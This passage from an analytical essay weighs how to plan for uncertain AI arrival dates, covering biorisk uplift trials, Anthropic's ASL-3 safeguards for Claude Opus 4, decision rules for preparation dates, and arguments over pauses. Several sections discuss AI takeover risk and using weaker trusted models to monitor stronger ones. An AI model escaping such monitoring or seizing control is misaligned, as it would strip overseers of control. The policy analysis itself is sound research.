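The models had often given wrong advice, so lack of manual skill can't explain all of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The 41% is an upper estimate, because people with bad plans might have failed at the bench even with good ones. Even so, the trial took eight weeks to run and six months to publish, and by then newer models had overtaken the ones it tested.

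Other laboratory trials have been too small to be very informative. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, and a pilot with ten, in which the AI group did somewhat better. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In contrast, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of work done on a computer, in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biological tasks as beginners with only the internet.

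AI can also help in a laboratory that skilled people run. In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed changes that made a standard procedure 79 times as efficient, but that result covers only one procedure. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

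### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before any of the larger trials had reported results. Its policy requires stricter protections for models that reach certain capability thresholds. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain them. The policy also requires the stricter protections when the company hasn't established that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, so uncertainty about the model's current capabilities is enough to trigger them.

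Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), but could no longer rule it out. It had ruled out the need for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but had started preparing because it expected later models to come closer to needing them. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time as Opus 4, under the older standard. In a computer-based trial, people using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, compared with 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

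ASL-3 added filters that check users' questions and the model's answers, and block a narrow class of dangerous material. It also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters needed moderately more computing and would sometimes block legitimate questions. It called the decision provisional and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

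Critics objected that outsiders could check little of the evidence. Ho and Berg noted that Anthropic set one marker of significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet, who scored 25%. That puts the marker at 125%, which no model could reach if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic hadn't published the range of scores or the marking scheme. Ho and Berg still judged the decision "largely justified", because the available tests couldn't rule the danger out. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from the same month, accused the company of retreating from earlier promises and noted that such policies were voluntary in the United States.

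Others doubted the danger itself. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2024) had described the research as young and often speculative. The Active Site trial later gave them some support. Its participants used several models, including Opus 4, without filters and showed no measurable gain on the main outcome. Opus 4 may therefore not have needed the protections. But the result came out nine months after the release, and its interval still included a 2.6-fold uplift. If Anthropic had waited for proof, it would have gone without the filters for those nine months and still not have had a clear answer.

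### Thresholds and filters since then

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut the number of biology blocks on that newer model by about 85% the same month. Too many of the blocks had stopped harmless work. The company's filters still covered fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve research or weapons.

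Anthropic had also been wrong about its own protections. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters had been off for contractors' exchanges with its models for 11 months, an average of about 400,000 exchanges a day. The company downgraded the verdict it had published in February. The experts' 0.4% estimate had assumed that safeguards were switched on.

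In September, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development," according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. The Active Site trial recruited only beginners, so its results are weak evidence of how much AI helps people who already have laboratory training.

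## Does uncertainty favour planning for an early date?

Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous. People often argue in a similar way that everyone should prepare for AI to reach human-level performance soon, because nobody can say when it will happen and it could be soon.

Uncertainty alone doesn't favour planning for an early date, because it also makes very late dates more likely. In the example with a median of 42 months, greater uncertainty raised the chances of both arrival within two years and arrival after more than six. Someone who would rather not prepare could use the same uncertainty to argue for waiting six years. The philosopher Toby Ord warns against this in the 2026 Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*. He expects many government ministers to hear that experts disagree and pick whichever credible date they prefer.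 He compares them to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

The mayor should prepare because an eruption would do far more damage than an unnecessary evacuation plan. The best date to be ready by depends on how the harm from being late compares with the harm from being early.

### The planning-date rule

Suppose a government wants some protection in place before AI reaches a certain level. Each month that the protection is late causes a loss of *L* (not a level of performance here). Each month that it is ready before anyone needs it causes a loss of *E*, which covers upkeep and the value of any useful activity that the protection prevents.

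Now suppose the government considers moving the date back by one month. If AI has already arrived by then, the extra month costs *L*. If it has not, the extra month saves *E*. Write *F* for the chance that AI arrives before the protection is ready. Delay is worthwhile as long as (1 − *F*) × *E* is greater than *F* × *L*, so the best date is the one at which the two are equal:

*F* = *E* / (*E* + *L*)

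If being ready late is four times as bad as being ready early, *F* is one-fifth, so the government should aim to be ready by the date when the chance that AI has arrived reaches 20%.

Shops can use the same rule to decide how much perishable stock to order. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) applies it to weather forecasts, for users who pay for protection in advance and suffer a loss if the weather is more severe than they prepared for. The table applies the rule to the 42-month forecast.

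| Cost of a month late, compared with a month early | Chance that AI arrives first | Best date, within a factor of 1.5 | Best date, within a factor of 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-quarter | 80% | 52 months | 64 months |
| Equal | 50% | 42 months | 42 months |
| 4 times | 20% | 34 months | 28 months |
| 10 times | 9% | 30 months | 22 months |
| 100 times | 1% | 24 months | 13 months |

If being early and being late are equally bad, uncertainty makes no difference to the best date to plan for. Greater uncertainty makes that date earlier if being late is worse, and later if being early is worse. If being late is four times as bad as being early, planning for the median instead of the best date raises the expected loss by about 40% under either forecast.

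These are dates for being ready, so the government has to subtract preparation time to find when to start. If preparation takes 24 months, the government should start in ten months under the narrower forecast and in four under the wider one. If preparation takes 30 months, the best starting date under the wider forecast was two months ago, so the government should start at once and accept a 25% chance of being late.

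If a forecast is very wide, the best date to have protections ready can be much earlier than the median. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but he gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. If being late is four times as bad as being early, he should want protections ready by about 2031.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues give a simpler test for decisions about whether to act at all. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of the event is greater than the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. For example, a measure might cost 5% of the loss it would prevent and help only if AI arrives within 24 months. It is worthwhile under the wider forecast, which gives a 13% chance of arrival by then, but not under the narrower one, which gives 1%. In this case, greater uncertainty favours preparing for early arrival. It also favours a measure with the same relative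 cost that helps only if AI takes more than 73.5 months.

Both rules use the forecaster's probabilities as given. If the event had been the AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, a planner considering a measure that cost 5% of the loss would have rejected it based on the superforecasters' probability of 2.3% and adopted it based on the AI experts' 8.6%.

### Estimating the two costs

Sarma and colleagues set out the usual case that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will still have gained trained staff and better ways to test AI.

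People may underestimate the harm from preparing too early because it is harder to see, and to blame on someone, than the harm from preparing too late. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present problems. Badly designed rules can favor large companies over small ones and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

They add that the argument that being late is worse than being early can justify almost any precaution if taken far enough. The table shows that the worse it is to be late, the closer the best date is to today, whatever the forecast. Anyone who concludes that protections are needed immediately on any plausible forecast is relying on an estimate of how much worse it is to be late than early, and should defend that estimate.

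The ratio is hard to measure. Cressie (2022), in *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, suggests a rough method for floods, which is to prepare for a river height that has only a 3% chance of being exceeded. He bases this on a statement by the head of Australia's insurance council that only 3% of the money spent on such disasters goes to prevention and planning, and 97% to cleaning up. Accepting a 3% chance of being late for AI would mean being ready within 26 months under the narrower forecast and 17 months under the wider one.

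But those percentages show how governments have divided their spending, not the harm done by being slightly too late. A country that spent more on prevention and had less to clean up would appear to need less caution. No such spending record exists for AI, so planners have to use judgment to set the ratio. The date isn't very sensitive to that choice, since raising the ratio from four to ten moves the date by only four to six months.

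### Costs that don't rise steadily

The rule assumes that every month of lateness does the same damage. But some harms, such as the theft of a dangerous model, happen once and can't be undone. Protection against the theft is equally useless whether it comes a month or two years afterward.

If the loss is a one-time amount *K*, a month's delay adds to the harm only if AI arrives during that month. The government should therefore be ready when the monthly chance of arrival, given that AI hasn't arrived yet, rises to *E* / *K*. If the loss is as bad as 60 months of being early, this threshold is 1.7%. The monthly chance reaches it in month 28 under the narrower forecast and month 22 under the wider one. If the loss is four times as large, the dates are months 23 and 13. An irreversible harm can justify an early date, but the best date still depends on the forecast unless the loss is practically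 unlimited.

The damage may also grow faster the longer the delay lasts. Cressie describes a loss function in which the cost of an error in one direction grows exponentially, while the cost in the other direction grows roughly in proportion to the error. When lateness is the worse error and the forecast is a bell curve, the best date is:

mean − ψσ² / 2

σ is the standard deviation, and ψ sets how quickly the harm from being late grows. With ψ at 0.1, being ten months late is about twice as bad as being ten months early, and being 30 months late is nearly eight times as bad as being 30 months early. If the mean is 42 months, the best date to plan for is 37 months with a standard deviation of 10 months, and 22 months with a standard deviation of 20. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the adjustment, from 5 months to 20. If the harm from being early or late grew at a steady rate, the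 adjustment would only double.

Some preparations work only for a limited time. For example, a filter designed for one generation of models may not work on the next. Suppose a measure works for only 24 months after it is ready. Under the narrower forecast, the best time to have it ready is month 29, which gives a 76% chance that human-level AI arrives while the measure still works. Under the wider forecast, the best time is month 23, and the chance is only 48%. For short-lived measures, uncertainty is therefore mainly a reason to look for alternatives that last longer.

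Rules can have the opposite problem, because governments find them hard to change. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for acting early because early choices tend to last. It points out that some of the internet's first technical decisions lasted even as risks emerged, and recommends building safety into early designs.

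Both arguments are sound, and they favour early rules that are easy to revise. A law that expires after two years unless legislators renew it does less damage if it proves premature. But it also gives companies a reason to delay complying in the hope that it lapses, so legislators may have to accept a permanent rule where compliance requires a large investment.

### False alarms

A planner who follows the rule will usually be ready too early. If being late is four times as bad as being early, AI will arrive after the planned date in 80% of cases. People who mistake that date for a forecast will think these were false alarms, even though the planner decided correctly.

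Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected powerful AI to arrive soon. In *What if the timelines are correct?*, Clark (2025) was concerned that people might regret some actions if it took longer. Companies could adopt security so strict that it makes work unpleasant, then abandon it after a backlash. Governments could require outside testing before every release, which would slow development. Campaigners could dramatize a particular misuse to get policymakers' attention. If the misuse never happened, the campaigners would look alarmist, and policymakers might ignore their next warning.

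Ord expects something similar to happen with *AI 2027*. The scenario was meant as an illustration, but many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. If 2027 passes without a transformation, the public may dismiss the whole concern. That risk is greater now that the AI Futures Project's forecasters do consider 2027 likely, having forecast in November that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive that year.

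Restrictions can also weaken a government's authority. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra published in April 2025, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they imposed heavy restrictions because of speculative risks. He cites the reaction to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that he considers relatively weak. Both companies protecting their interests and scholars who objected on principle opposed it.

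In the planning rule, losing credibility through false alarms adds to the harm of being early. If it doubled that harm, being late would be twice as bad as being early, rather than four times as bad. The best date would move from 34 months to 38 under the narrower forecast, and from 28 to 34 under the wider one. Both new dates are still before the median, so false alarms weaken the case for early preparation but don't reverse it.

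Planners can limit the damage from an early date that passes uneventfully by stating the odds. "We are preparing for a one-in-five chance" remains true even if nothing happens. This may help only so much because, as Ord notes, most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining. Some preparations, such as training staff to test AI systems, don't require a public prediction.

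### The value of waiting

Waiting can be sensible if it produces a better forecast. In the 42-month example, if being late is four times as bad as being early, moving from the wider forecast to the narrower one halves the expected loss from the best plan, from the equivalent of being 26 months early to 13. But a planner who waits for the better forecast may no longer have time to use it.

To weigh being ready too early against being ready too late, suppose human-level AI will arrive in either 24 or 60 months, with equal probability, and preparation takes 24 months. Suppose also that each month early carries a penalty of 1 and each month late a penalty of 4. Starting now gives a penalty of 0 if AI arrives in month 24 and 36 if it arrives in month 60, for an average of 18.

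If a study will reveal the true date in six months, the planner can wait for the result before starting. If the date is month 60, the planner can still be ready exactly on time. If it is month 24, the planner will be six months late, for a penalty of 24. The average penalty is 12, which is lower than the average for starting now. Waiting remains better as long as the study takes less than nine months, or less than 3.6 months if lateness is ten times as bad as earliness.

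The case for waiting also depends on how likely the study is to succeed. If it has only a 50% chance of settling the question within six months, and the planner starts at that point without an answer if it fails, the average cost is 19.5, so starting now is again better.

Few people planning for AI can count on a decisive study. Ord thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to be resolved until the events happen, when only crude responses will be possible. New evidence can still change forecasts substantially, as METR's report on Anthropic did in November 2026, but experts disagreed about what that evidence meant. To justify waiting, a planner therefore needs to know which measurement is coming, when it is due, and which decision it would change.

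Governments can also help to produce the evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this should be the first aim of AI regulation. They warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, and that calls for more evidence were used to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. Those examples show that an industry can abuse the demand for evidence, but not how much evidence a government should require before restricting AI, where some of the feared harms have not yet occurred.

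### Warning signs as triggers

A government could decide in advance to act when it sees a particular sign, instead of choosing a date. This avoids paying for protection years too soon, but only works if the sign comes early enough. If preparation takes 24 months and the sign appears 12 months before human-level AI arrives, the protection will be a year late. The government can avoid this delay by doing 12 months of the work, the slowest parts, before the sign appears.

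Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan disagree about whether such signs will come in time. Narayanan expects progress to be gradual enough to give warning, and says that if none comes, the most likely reason is that people weren't measuring the right things. Cotra fears that companies will use AI mainly to speed up their own research. The outside world would then see little change until very capable systems emerged, perhaps after only a few years.

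Cotra tests Narayanan's view with a hypothetical trial in which AI successfully guides random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hopes that earlier tests would show the danger approaching, and he would rather screen the materials than stop AI development. Cotra asks what to do if the first trial already gives this result. He accepts that some form of pause could then be justified, if the evidence is compelling and attackers couldn't use an open model instead. Cotra replies that people who got this result in 2027 might wish they had restricted open models in 2025. Narayanan doubts that a future risk justifies restricting them now, without much more evidence that AI's advice is what attackers lack.

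The Active Site trial has since given a reassuring result for beginners doing much less dangerous laboratory work, but such trials are too slow to give warning about the newest models.

Narayanan also objects that without some gradual, observable measure, the case for costly preparation is like saying that aliens might land tomorrow. The planning rule partly meets this objection, because no measured trend implies a substantial chance of aliens arriving within five years, whereas several AI forecasts give a substantial chance of transformative AI by then. But he is right that the probability has to come from something people can observe. Otherwise the date the rule gives will reflect only the planner's fears.

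The two agree most on transparency. Cotra asks whether he would change his mind if companies' internal records showed AI being given broad authority, including over large sums of money. He says this would be very strong evidence, and that he supports making such information available because it restricts companies much less than a ban on open models. METR's study of Anthropic was a step in that direction, but outsiders still can't check its most important conclusions because of the redactions.

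Even a clear sign may not lead to action. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people hesitate because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps by making it acceptable to leave. An experiment on students in a smoky room is only an analogy for governments, but it suggests that agreeing on a trigger in advance would help because no official would have to be the first to raise the alarm.

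Sarma and colleagues favor concrete triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They are wary of triggers that would automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Similarly, in the virology surveys, the median estimate of the risk was no higher after AI had matched the top team.

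Their software trigger also shows how hard it is to define a sign. Some would say AI agents met the condition when they wrote a web browser and a C compiler, but others would object that the results were imperfect. A usable trigger has to specify the task, the success rate and who will judge the result.

The right signal for governments to act on depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, before companies release it, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait until AI measurably affects jobs and wages. But retraining programs and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments need to build them before layoffs begin.

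### Measures that help on any date

If being ready early has no downside, the rule gives an *F* of zero, and it is best to be ready as soon as possible. Clark calls measures with no such downside "no regret" actions. His examples are independent testing of AI, better monitoring of its economic effects, stronger security at AI companies, and investment in chip factories and electricity.

People with very different forecasts support some of the same measures. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint statement by three people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and two researchers, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change society gradually over decades. All five want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and research on making AI behave as intended. They also agree that AI should not control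 critical systems on its own, and that governments should watch for rapid progress made in secret.

The forecasts in that statement have held up less well than its recommendations. In November 2025 all five expected that AI would still be unable in early 2029 to make new scientific discoveries independently. OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 already make that forecast doubtful, but they don't weaken the case for audits or whistleblower protection.

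However, few measures are completely free of regret. An expert who tests AI for the government is unavailable for other work. Clark's examples of chip factories and electricity are also open to dispute, because more computing power could make AI arrive sooner and leave less time for everything else on his list. A measure belongs in this group only if it is worth doing even when AI arrives late.

Clark himself thought these measures would almost certainly be insufficient if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027. Sarma and colleagues similarly warn that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. A government that takes those timelines seriously would have to consider measures it might later regret. To judge them, it would still need to estimate both costs.

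## Who should prepare for early, middle or late arrival

A government can use the planning-date rule to decide when one protection should be ready. People with limited time or money also have to choose which arrival dates to prepare for, because some work is useful only if human-level AI arrives within a year or two, while other work takes a decade to produce results.

The expected value of preparing for a scenario is its probability multiplied by how much good a given effort does if that scenario turns out to be true. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, late arrival has an 80% chance, and a month of work does three times as much good if AI arrives early. Preparing for early arrival then has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and preparing for late arrival has a higher one, 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The two would be equal if work did four times as much good in the early scenario.

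One person can pick whichever option has the highest expected value, but a large group should usually prepare for several dates, because the best opportunities to prepare for any one date run out. If each doubling of effort on a scenario adds the same amount of good in that scenario, the group should divide its effort in proportion to each scenario's claim. In this example, 43% would go to early arrival and 57% to late arrival.

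### Three dates for automated AI research

In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill compare the leverage of work in three scenarios, setting aside how likely each one is. They describe the note as rough.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Who is likely to be ahead | State of the world |
|---|---|---|
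| 2027 | One of today's leading US companies | Much like today, with no binding international agreement on advanced AI |
| 2035 | Probably the US, with a substantial chance of China | Society has had about a decade to get used to AI at today's level or better |
| 2045 | The US or China, about equally likely | AI has long been part of the economy, and safety researchers have had 20 more years |

Some work suits one arrival date better than another. A detailed plan for using existing safety techniques is most valuable if human-level AI arrives in 2027. Recruiting students or supporting candidates for junior political offices makes more sense for the later dates, because both take years to have an effect.

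People often argue that early arrival deserves the most attention because the danger of AI taking over from humanity is greater and fewer people are working on it. Taylor and MacAskill accept both points but think the argument is incomplete. Preventing a takeover does more good if the society that survives is likely to flourish than if it is likely to become a dictatorship. They therefore calculate leverage in two ways:

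- For work against takeover, it is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover.
- For work on improving the future, such as preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup, it is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

### Where the middle date gets its advantage

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying four probabilities. The product is the chance of what they call a near-best future, assuming for simplicity that nothing else can prevent one. Each probability is conditional on success in the rows above it. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell, and the last row gives the products of the figures above it.

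| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control of almost everything by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, mainly war and engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values having power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Those people reflecting well and reaching agreements with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
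| All four | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Taylor's reasoning for the first row shows why the middle date has the lowest risk. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a lead that no rival could resist, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining such a lead, and a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it does. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%. For 2035 the American risk is lower because slower progress gives people time to guard against a coup. The total is about 20%. For 2045 she gives China a 50% chance of the decisive lead, which alone contributes 25 percentage points of risk.

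Forethought reports that a future without takeover is worth 30% to 50% more in the middle scenario than in the early one, and 55% to 90% more than in the late one. The 90% comes from an arithmetic error. The note gives Taylor's product for 2045, the late scenario, as 0.14, but her inputs multiply to 0.157, so her middle scenario is worth 75% more than her late one, not 93%. With the printed inputs, the two authors' estimates range from about 60% to 75%, and the middle scenario is still worth the most.

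Most of 2035's advantage over 2027 comes from the third and fourth rows. If those rows were the same for every date, 2035 would beat 2027 by only 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers for both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is especially unsure of the fourth. Concentrated power also affects the third row, since a smaller ruling group is less likely to include anyone with good values. Neither Taylor nor MacAskill shows a calculation of this effect.

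Both authors warn that they could easily have ranked the early scenario highest had they made their estimates on another day. They care more about the general point that the value of success differs between dates. Readers who accept that point but distrust the estimates have little reason to prefer 2035 to 2027 on these grounds alone.

### Why workers and funders get different advice

On these figures, removing one percentage point of takeover risk in the 2035 scenario does as much good as removing 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. People who work against takeover should concentrate on the 2027 scenario if they could remove more than 1.3 to 1.5 times as many points of risk there as in the 2035 scenario.

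Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field can prepare for early arrival. If AI research is automated by the end of 2027, there won't be time to train many newcomers, so experienced people who can start immediately will be scarce. Governments and other institutions will also have had less time to address the danger, which leaves more for a small group to do.

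The same shortage of people makes early arrival worse for funders. They would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before the end of 2027. By 2035 they could have built up new organizations. They might also be able to use AI systems, if there is a period when AI can do a safety researcher's job and people can still control it. It would be much easier to add large numbers of these systems than to hire as many people.

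Funders' resources may grow too. Taylor and MacAskill cite annual growth of 10% to 25% in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and funds much AI safety work. At those rates, resources would grow to between two and six times their current level in eight years. But other donors and governments will probably be spending more by then, so each dollar may achieve less. Taylor and MacAskill conclude that funders should aim for dates closer to 2035.

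They give no figures for how much risk anyone could remove at any of the dates, so their division between workers and funders comes from multiplying a judgment about one factor by a guess about the other. The division is still reasonable, because the shortage of time to hire and train people doesn't depend on the numbers in the table.

For work on improving the future, they tentatively favor late dates such as 2045. They expect takeover to be less likely then, because researchers will know more and slower progress makes it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones. On the other hand, today's models understand human values well because they learn from human writing, and a later kind of AI might lack that understanding.

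Taylor and MacAskill don't know whether a given effort would improve the future more under early or late arrival. People will understand the problems better by 2045, but today's safety researchers have unusual influence because many of them work at leading AI companies or collaborate with them. These researchers might have much less influence over a government project or a Chinese company. If, for illustration, the chance of avoiding takeover were 70% under early arrival and 90% under late arrival, the same improvement would be worth 29% more under late arrival, but a 22% loss of influence would cancel that advantage.

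### Ord's case for covering many dates

Toby Ord objects to choosing a single date. In his Forethought essay, he gives an 80% range for transformative AI of three to a hundred years from now. His range is wide partly because well-informed people disagree, and anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that some equally capable people are badly mistaken. His other reason is that many of these people have wide ranges themselves.

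When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for later. By that forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65% chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo now expects this level of AI much sooner, but others who have read the same evidence don't.

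Ord thinks people who prepare for later dates should expect a different world. By 2035, new companies may be leading, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed public opinion about regulation. He therefore advises them to put less weight on plans that depend on today's leaders and to spend less time following daily AI news.

Ord also defends slow projects. In 2009, he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord once thought there was no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect, but he now considers that a weak argument. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he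 guesses that it is still the best about half the time once AI timelines are taken into account.

Ord is concerned with the combined effort of everyone trying to make AI go well, so each person need not prepare for every possible arrival date. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to prepare for early arrival. He thinks specialists in AI risk may do too little work whose benefits would come later, though he says he doesn't know exactly how they divide their time.

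Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organization Redwood Research, replied in a comment that most people should still focus on early arrival. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thinks work aimed at early arrival has more leverage, because fewer people are doing it, the danger is greater, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. He expects this work to remain useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late arrival would if AI comes early.

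Another reader disputed this last point, saying that AI companies had used the prospect of early arrival to justify pushing the technology forward themselves. Greenblatt had more sympathy for a different objection, close to Taylor and MacAskill's conclusion. If much of the work should go toward improving the future, and that work has more leverage if arrival is later, then fewer people should concentrate on early arrival. He disagreed with both premises but was very unsure.

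Ord's 20% and Greenblatt's 50% both refer to arrival within about five years, but Greenblatt is forecasting the automation of AI research, which would probably come before the broader transformation Ord is forecasting. If a group divides its effort in proportion to probability times leverage, the share for early arrival depends on its estimates of both.

| Leverage of early work, compared with later work | Share for early arrival at 20% | Share for early arrival at 50% |
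|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 50% |
| Twice as high | 33% | 67% |
| Four times as high | 50% | 80% |

Ord and Greenblatt could therefore agree about leverage and still recommend dividing effort quite differently. Preparing for early arrival deserves more than half of the effort under Ord's probability only if it has more than four times the leverage of preparing for later arrival, whereas any advantage in leverage is enough under Greenblatt's.

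### One researcher's choice

Suppose a researcher can either take a job testing current AI models or spend five years on a doctorate in a neglected part of AI safety. If human-level AI arrives within five years, the testing job is worth 3 units of good and the unfinished doctorate is worth nothing. If it arrives later, the doctorate is worth 3, but the job is worth only 1 because many other people will have learned to do the same tests.

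| | Worth if AI arrives early | Worth if AI arrives late | Expected value at a 20% chance of early arrival | Expected value at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing job | 3 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Doctorate | 0 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

At 20% the researcher should start the doctorate, and at 50% the researcher should take the job. The two options are equal at 40%.

The switching point also depends on the disputed claims about leverage. If Greenblatt is right that early work stays useful, the testing job might be worth 2 instead of 1 when AI arrives late, and the researcher should switch to it once the chance of early arrival reaches 25%. Ord says a person's best option is often much better than the alternatives. If that is true of the doctorate, it might be worth 5 in the late case and remain the better choice up to a 57% chance of early arrival.

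Taylor and MacAskill's argument also affects this choice. Suppose the 3 for the testing job counts only how much the job reduces the risk of takeover. MacAskill's figures imply that the future the job protects is worth about a third less if AI arrives early, which cuts the 3 to 2. The two options are then equal at 50%, so even someone who shares Greenblatt's forecast would have no clear reason to choose the job.

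### Calls to pause or slow down

So far, the probability of each date has been fixed. Governments and companies could also try to change it by slowing AI development.

After forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. They would prefer an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement between governments. They argue that companies are not on course to make such a system reliably follow human intentions, and that using an unreliable one to design its successors would be extremely dangerous. They also think China could probably steal the training method, and perhaps the model itself.

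Members of the group wanted a slower pace even before the November forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that their July plan would have spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The forecast made that demand more urgent, but their worries about control and theft apply no matter when such a system arrives.

Taylor and MacAskill's estimates give only limited support to a pause. In their scenarios, a later arrival usually means improvements were harder to find, so progress also stays slower after companies automate AI research. Much of the benefit of arriving later comes from that slower progress. A pause wouldn't make improvements harder to find, so progress could be just as fast once it ended, unless governments also limited the pace afterward. A pause would still have the drawbacks of delay, including more time for China to catch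 up, and would need to produce enough safety research or regulation to outweigh them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people involved), and a slower pace for the most advanced models.

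In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's first essay. But he adds that Anthropic was already winning the race it proposed to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company might gain from rules that hold back its competitors. This is a good reason to have someone else set the limits, but the limits may still be necessary.

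Not everyone who takes METR's study of Anthropic seriously plans around 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. He criticizes both plans that assume the world has longer than 2027 and plans that fail if AI takes longer. He knows of no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, thinks a takeover is possible within six to twelve months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

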